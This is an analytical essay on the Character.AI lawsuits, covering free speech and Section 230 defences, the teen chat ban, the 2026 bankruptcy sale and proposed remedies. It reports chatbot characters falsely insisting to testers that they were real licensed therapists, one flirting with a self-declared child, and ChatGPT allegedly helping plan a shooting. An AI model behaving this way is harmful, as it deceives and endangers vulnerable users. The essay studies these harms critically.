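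Courts have disagreed about whether apps and social media platforms are products. Conway followed a Florida case against the ride-hailing company Lyft, in which a man hit by a driver claimed the app had distracted her. Conway distinguished an app's design from the ideas it conveys.

Garcia alleged design faults including a lack of age checks, no way to report problems and no way for users to exclude indecent content.

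Garcia's complaint about human mannerisms fits this division less well. Conway listed the mannerisms as a design choice, but they include stammering and "Uhm", which are also part of the messages. Conway reasoned that harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. A critic could object that if a complaint is about design whenever a different design would have prevented the words, almost any complaint about words can become a complaint about design.

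### Jain's reaction and the podcast with Lessig

In a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology, Jain said Judge Conway had recognised Garcia's right to hold companies accountable for "marketing a defective product that led to her child's death". Conway had decided only that Garcia could try to prove this. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) called the decision "truly historic" and identified the central issue as whether the language model itself is a defective product. That goes a little further than the ruling, in which Conway treated the app, but not the ideas expressed in it, as a product.

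Garcia still saw the defence as a threat. In September 2025, she told a Senate subcommittee that the court had rejected it only "so far", and asked Congress to make clear that the First Amendment is no defence for exploiting children through AI (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*).

Jain returned to the subject on 31 July 2025 in *AI is the Next Free Speech Battleground*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode with Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. The organisation's recap, *What Would We Lose If Machines Had Legal "Speech"?*, links the discussion to a 2021 essay in which Lessig argued that the First Amendment does not protect "replicants", his term for machines that generate speech without human intention behind it. He argues from the amendment's purpose, which he takes to be protecting human expression in a democracy. This supports Jain's position better than the flag-burning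 cases do, because it explains why a human author should matter. But citizens in a democracy also need information, which is a reason to protect listeners' access to speech whatever its source.

According to the recap, Jain called listeners' rights a back door to complete immunity and said courts were having to govern AI after the damage was done. Immunity would not be complete, because companies can be liable for some speech, including fraud and defamation. But given how the older media cases ended, she had reason to fear that a win for the company would defeat most of Garcia's claims.

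### The free speech critics and a middle view

Civil liberties groups worried more about what governments could do if chatbot output had no free speech protection than about Character.AI itself. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, warned that officials would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. Private litigants could also sue to force developers to remove ideas they dislike. EFF gave the example of a government banning chatbots that criticise it.

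If a chatbot's output isn't speech because the model intends nothing, as Jain argues, then an explanation of the case against a president's policies is no more protected than encouragement to commit suicide. A court could still protect the explanation by finding a human choice behind it, but it would then have to look for such choices in Character.AI's product too.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) said the ruling "misses the mark" and expressed surprise that a conversation in words might not count as speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also defended protection for AI output, while urging companies to work tirelessly to prevent more deaths. Becca Branum of CDT was less alarmed by the ruling itself. She regarded it as a punt, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), and the judge had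 indeed declined to decide the question yet.

Some specialists think a chatbot's output can be protected speech while its maker remains liable for some of the harm. In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, Jane Bambauer, who teaches First Amendment and injury law at the University of Florida, disagreed with Conway about speech but agreed with her decision to limit the product claims to defects in the app. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center similarly said at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in September that neither extreme is right and that only some of what developers do is expressive.

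The middle view would probably leave Garcia with a smaller case. A court can require age checks without objecting to any idea, and a false claim to be a licensed therapist resembles ordinary consumer deception. But the older media cases would make it harder to win claims that depend on what the Daenerys character wrote to Sewell, including its last message. Jain therefore had something to gain from arguing that the output wasn't speech, even though much of her design argument doesn't require it.

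### Why Section 230 fits generated text poorly

Character.AI relied on its users' rights and so also avoided saying whose words the messages were. That question is central to Section 230, which covers only information supplied by "another information content provider". A company that runs a model has at least helped to create the model's replies.

In a suit against TikTok, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that Section 230 protects a service from liability for other people's speech but not for its own. The court drew on *Moody* to treat TikTok's recommendations as TikTok's own expression. On that reasoning, a chatbot company weakens any Section 230 defence if it seeks First Amendment protection by claiming its chatbot's output as its own speech. The decision doesn't bind courts in Florida.

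Courts have also let claims about design proceed when users wrote the content. A Massachusetts decision in Meta's *Appendix to Extension Application* (2026) held that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims over how Meta had designed its platform. Techdirt's *liability* reports that a Munich court ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries, which the court treated as Google's own content. German law has no Section 230, so the ruling does not indicate how an American court would decide, but the reasoning about who produced the text is similar.

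Section 230 might still protect Character.AI from liability for what users write in a character's profile, such as a claim to be a licensed therapist. If the character then insists in conversation that it has a licence, a court might have to decide how much the user's instructions contributed to that claim.

### The settlement and the next case

The January 2026 settlement ended Garcia's case before a court decided whether Character.AI's output was speech. Midwestern Citizen's *When Chatbots Talk* describes the settlement as part of a package covering similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas. Other lawyers can still cite Conway's ruling, but as a trial judge's preliminary decision it binds no other court.

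OpenAI now faces the same dispute in a federal suit over a shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct. Garcia's son was a listener in the legal sense, but the widow's husband had no part in the alleged conversations. If OpenAI based its defence on users' rights, it would have to explain why the gunman's interest in receiving ChatGPT's answers should defeat a claim over someone else's death.

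## Character.AI's safety measures and the binding rules Jain wants

Garcia's case ended without a court order requiring Character.AI to change its product. The company made its safety changes voluntarily, and Jain objects that such changes come too late and do too little. In October 2026, when the company went bankrupt and put its models and its users' chats up for sale, state attorneys general also objected that a new owner could undo the changes.

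### From a new age rating to a ban on teenage chat

Character.AI first raised its app store rating from 12 and up to 17 and up, shortly before Garcia sued. Jain told the Center for Humane Technology that the company seemed to be improving its practices after its August 2024 deal with Google, though she called this conjecture. Camille Carlton thought the company was reacting to two months of bad press. The new rating didn't keep younger teenagers out, because the company's own minimum age stayed at 13 for another year.

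Character.AI introduced a first set of safety features on the day Garcia filed her suit, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* (2025). By March 2025 the company had given Marketplace a longer list. More prominent disclaimers told users that characters were not real people and shouldn't be relied on for facts or advice. If the software detected certain language about suicide or self-harm, a pop-up directed the user to a crisis line. Users under 18 got a separate version of the model, with stricter filters on its replies and fewer characters to choose from.

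The pop-ups addressed a failure Jain had described. In her side's 2024 tests, none appeared even when a tester repeatedly said they definitely planned to die. The disclaimers were less promising, because the app already had one when therapist characters insisted to Jain's testers that they were real, and a lonely user may well believe the character over the disclaimer.

The teen model could protect only users the company knew were teenagers. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, describes a test by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in which a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. The reporter was an adult and presumably had an adult account, but a child who had lied about their age would also have had one.

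On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, though they could still use characters to make videos, stories and streams. Until then they could chat for two hours a day, a limit the company would gradually lower. Futurism's *Scratch That* reported that the company planned to identify under-18s with its own tool, which analyses users' chats and connected accounts. It would also use outside services such as Persona, with facial recognition or government ID if those methods failed, according to TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the ban as in effect from 25 November.

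### Jain's reply to the ban

Jain called the ban a "good first step" that the company should have taken before launch. In Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on Character.AI’s New Age Restriction* (2025), she described it as part of an industry playbook in which companies launch globally, harm young people and then change as little as possible. She named four gaps.

Two of them were how the company would check ages and how it would protect privacy while doing so. The company had named some of its methods, but that doesn't show how often they misjudge someone's age. The privacy worry is well founded, since a tool that guesses age from chats has to analyse conversations that may be very intimate.

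Jain also said the company had not addressed how suddenly losing access might affect young users who had become emotionally dependent. This is somewhat at odds with her call a year earlier for a moratorium on these chatbots for under-18s, since any ban would cut some users off. Her point is stronger as a criticism of how the company carried out its ban. Users had less than four weeks to end a relationship that may have lasted months, and a shrinking time limit does not in itself support them through that.

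The last gap matters most to her wider argument. The ban left in place the human-like features that she believes make people dependent, and adults still had full access to them. She told Bloomberg Law, in an interview quoted by Bloomberg Government, that the ban "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently".

Matthew Bergman, who brought the Character.AI suits with Jain, was much more positive, saying in the same article that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen another company take responsibility in this way. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a tech industry trade group, compared the ban to age ratings for films and video games and saw it as self-regulation working as it should. She said it would not end the existing lawsuits, since it couldn't undo what had already happened.

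### The Facebook episode and the question of motive

Jain's distrust goes back to the hate speech her team documented in Assam. She told the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect that her team had seen a pattern like the one before the genocide in Myanmar, and had taken its findings to Facebook's leadership and human rights team. She said the warning "fell on deaf ears", apart from the "trusted partner" offer. She now regards negotiating with such companies as "a fool's errand".

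One company's conduct in 2018 and 2019 is thin evidence about another's in 2025. The dates of Character.AI's own changes are more useful.

| When | What Character.AI changed | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before October 2024 | App store rating raised to 17+ | Bad press; licensing deal with Google |
| 22 October 2024 | First set of safety features | Garcia sued the same day |
| By March 2025 | Teen model, crisis pop-ups, stronger disclaimers | Garcia's suit and the Texas suit were pending |
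| 29 October 2025 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s announced | More lawsuits, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry, and a new Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |

Outside pressure clearly played a large part in the ban. Nolan reported that the company cited inquiries from regulators. In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, the company also said the ban was "the right thing to do" given the questions people had raised about teenagers and chatbots. Both explanations can be true. No law or court required the ban, and the company said it was going further than its competitors.

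Jain's case for binding rules doesn't depend on the company having bad motives. If lawsuits and regulators made it act, they achieved in about a year what requests alone might never have, and the company might relax once that pressure ended. Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay also wanted the ban backed by law. He said in Fairplay's *Statement on Character.AI’s Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025) that companies such as Instagram had usually broken promises made under pressure.

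### What the bankruptcy did to the voluntary measures

Character.AI's parent company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which lets a company reorganise or sell its assets under court supervision. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice warning the court that the limits on minors were incomplete, that nothing compelled the company to keep them and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

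Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft contract included none of the nine conditions the states had set for a sale. The states did obtain an independent monitor to review what would happen to users' chats. By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale in its planned form. The sale involved more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General, 2026). Teenagers could keep an account for features other than chat, so the number of minors' accounts doesn't show that the chat ban failed.

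The company announced the auction result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition is to get the brand, apps and AI models for over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney is to pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs had existed for less than three weeks. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identified its backer as the investment firm Octave Advisors, which the company named only after the judge insisted.

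The company says no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer. This looks like a concession to the states, but it has the same weakness as the teen model, because children who registered as adults will have their chats transferred with everyone else's unless the company has identified them. The company also describes the buyer as committed to its safety standards, but mentions nothing that would oblige the buyer to keep the chat ban. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

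### What it would mean to disgorge a model

Jain told the Center for Humane Technology in 2024 that Garcia hoped the courts would, among other things, make companies put proper safeguards in place before launch and order disgorgement, which requires a company to give up gains from wrongdoing. Traditionally that meant money, but the FTC has extended it to data and the models companies build with it. Jain wondered whether disgorgement would mean destroying Character.AI's model, somehow removing the data it was trained on, or retraining it with "healthy prompts".

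Companies have had to destroy models before. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) cites a 2022 order that required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its Kurbo programme to destroy any models built with personal information that Kurbo had collected from children under 13. Everalbum, a photo app company, had to destroy models built with users' biometric data.

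Removing only the unlawful data is harder. Training changes a model's internal numbers, and deleting a chat log afterwards doesn't change them back. To be confident that the chats had no remaining influence, a company would probably have to train the model again without them. Training the existing model further on healthier examples is easier and might make the chatbot safer, but the company would keep what it had gained from the data, so this is hardly disgorgement.

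Garcia's case settled in January 2026, so no judge had to choose between these options. The bankruptcy court now faces a similar choice. On 20 November the attorneys general asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on that data, from the sale. Character.AI acknowledges training on users' conversations. According to the states' filings, the company told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If the records are reliable, the court could treat some models differently from others. Jones wanted the sale paused until someone had examined them.

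Under the terms announced on 2 December, the buyer gets the models but not the minors' chats. If the company trained the models on those chats, the buyer still gets much of the chats' commercial value. But destroying the models would leave less money for creditors and might close the app to millions of adults.

### A menu of court orders

Jain and seven co-authors set out a fuller list of remedies in *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026. For the paper, three organisations, including Tech Justice Law, reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies, among them FTC orders and settlements with tobacco and e-cigarette companies. They concluded that damages alone rarely change how a company behaves, especially one that can easily afford them, and that courts should also order changes to the product.

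Some of their proposals directly address problems in the Character.AI cases. A court could ban replies that use emotional manipulation to prolong a conversation, require that minors get a version without human-like features by default, and limit what a chatbot remembers about a user. An independent monitor would check that the company complied. The authors have less confidence in parental controls and other tools that users must find and switch on, because few do. They leave out staff training and most remedies that rely on users' consent, which people tend to give without thinking.

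They admit that it is technically difficult to confirm that a company subject to disgorgement has fully destroyed data or a model, and that enforcement agencies often lack the staff and skills to check. They also suggest letting researchers study the data before the company deletes it. That would preserve evidence, but people whose private chats were used unlawfully might not want anyone else reading them.

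Most of their precedents are settlements or agreed orders, in which defendants may have accepted more than a judge would impose on a company that contested the case to judgment. A court would also have to consider the free speech objections to any order that changed what a chatbot may say. The argument that damages have little effect on rich companies applies better to Meta, which a New Mexico jury ordered to pay $375 million, than to Character.AI, whose winning bids came to little more than $50 million.

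### What Jain wants from lawmakers

Jain's most detailed public requests came on 8 October 2025, when she testified to a Georgia Senate study committee with Garcia and her colleague Melodi Dinçer. Courthouse News' *Georgia lawmakers grapple with AI threats to children* (2025) reported that she asked the state to:

- define AI systems as products, so that product liability law applies to them
- ban the collection of data on users under 18
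- require a "safety-oriented memory" that spots warning signs and prompts a suitable response
- limit the length of conversations
- ban AI platforms from offering unlicensed professional services.

The second and third requests are in tension. A chatbot can't detect that a 15-year-old has become more desperate over several weeks unless it keeps some record of what the teenager said. A law could allow companies to store such information only for safety, but that is a narrower rule than a ban on collection.

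The committee unanimously adopted its final report that December, and members filed two bipartisan bills based on it in February 2026, according to the Georgia Senate's *Georgia Senators File Bipartisan Bills to Protect Kids Online* (2026).

At the federal level, Jain's organisation endorsed the AI LEAD Act on 1 October 2025. The bill, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people bring product liability claims against AI companies under federal law. Carlton had explained a year earlier that product liability law varies between states, so Garcia's suit might have gone differently elsewhere. The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the day before Character.AI announced its ban, would prohibit AI companions for minors and require age checks. That is close to the moratorium Jain had proposed. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its current term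 ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

California has gone further with SB 243, a companion chatbot law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, tell people they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, and, every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue, a right Jain values. But the law doesn't keep minors off companion chatbots, and its break reminders are much weaker than the conversation limits she proposed in Georgia.

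Jain also wants a federal data privacy law, which the US lacks. She told the Global Centre that Europe's privacy law is the strongest in the world but is "woefully under enforced", so she doesn't think a good statute is enough by itself. She wants lawmakers to regulate product design rather than individual pieces of content, the lesson she drew from Assam.

Jain's broadest proposal is to write a duty of care or a duty of loyalty into law. The duty of loyalty is stricter because it would stop companies from putting their own interests ahead of their users', much as a doctor mustn't prescribe a drug for profit. Jain likes these duties because lawmakers wouldn't have to predict every future harm, but she calls the chances of either becoming law "slim".

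She also reported that fellow litigators say companies already owe their customers a duty under existing law, and that a new one might be redundant or even weaker. Judge Conway's ruling partly supports them, since she found that Garcia had alleged enough for an ordinary duty of care. But she was one trial judge applying Florida law at an early stage of the case. A statute could settle the matter for every court if its text made clear that it added to existing duties rather than replacing them.

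### Privacy, displaced teenagers and adults' choices

Any rule that treats minors differently requires a company to work out who is a minor, and that affects adults too. Chapman and colleagues accept much of this objection. They note that facial age estimation struggles near the cut-off and may work less well for some racial groups, while ID checks exclude people without documents. Some minors will always get through. They recommend offering several methods, deleting the data right after the check, and measuring both how many children get through and how many adults the system wrongly blocks. These precautions reduce the loss of privacy but don't eliminate it.

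A ban can also push teenagers to worse sites. Jain has described small sites picking up Character.AI's former users. She can reply that this happens when one company acts alone, and that a law would also cover its competitors. Such a law would probably work against large firms that depend on the app stores, but much less well against a site that one person runs from another country.

It also matters what teenagers would lose under a ban. Courthouse News cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they used AI companions, so a ban would affect far more people than the few whose families have sued. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025 because he feared it could amount to a total ban on minors using such tools. Jain said in 2024 that there was very little to suggest children had benefited from Character.AI. That is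 a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that there are no benefits. The default version for minors that she and her co-authors proposed in 2026, with the human-like features removed, seems better than the complete moratorium because teenagers could still use a chatbot for homework or stories.

For adults, the objection is that people should be free to talk to whatever they like. Jain has not proposed banning adults from companion chatbots, but she wants the products redesigned for them as well. Her case is strongest where the product deceives people, because someone who confides in a chatbot believing it is a licensed therapist has not freely chosen to confide in a chatbot. It is weaker for an adult who knows the character is software and enjoys it because it seems human. Chapman and colleagues would accommodate that person. Where a complete ban on a feature isn't appropriate, they would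 have the company switch it off by default and let users turn it back on, with a visible warning about the risks.
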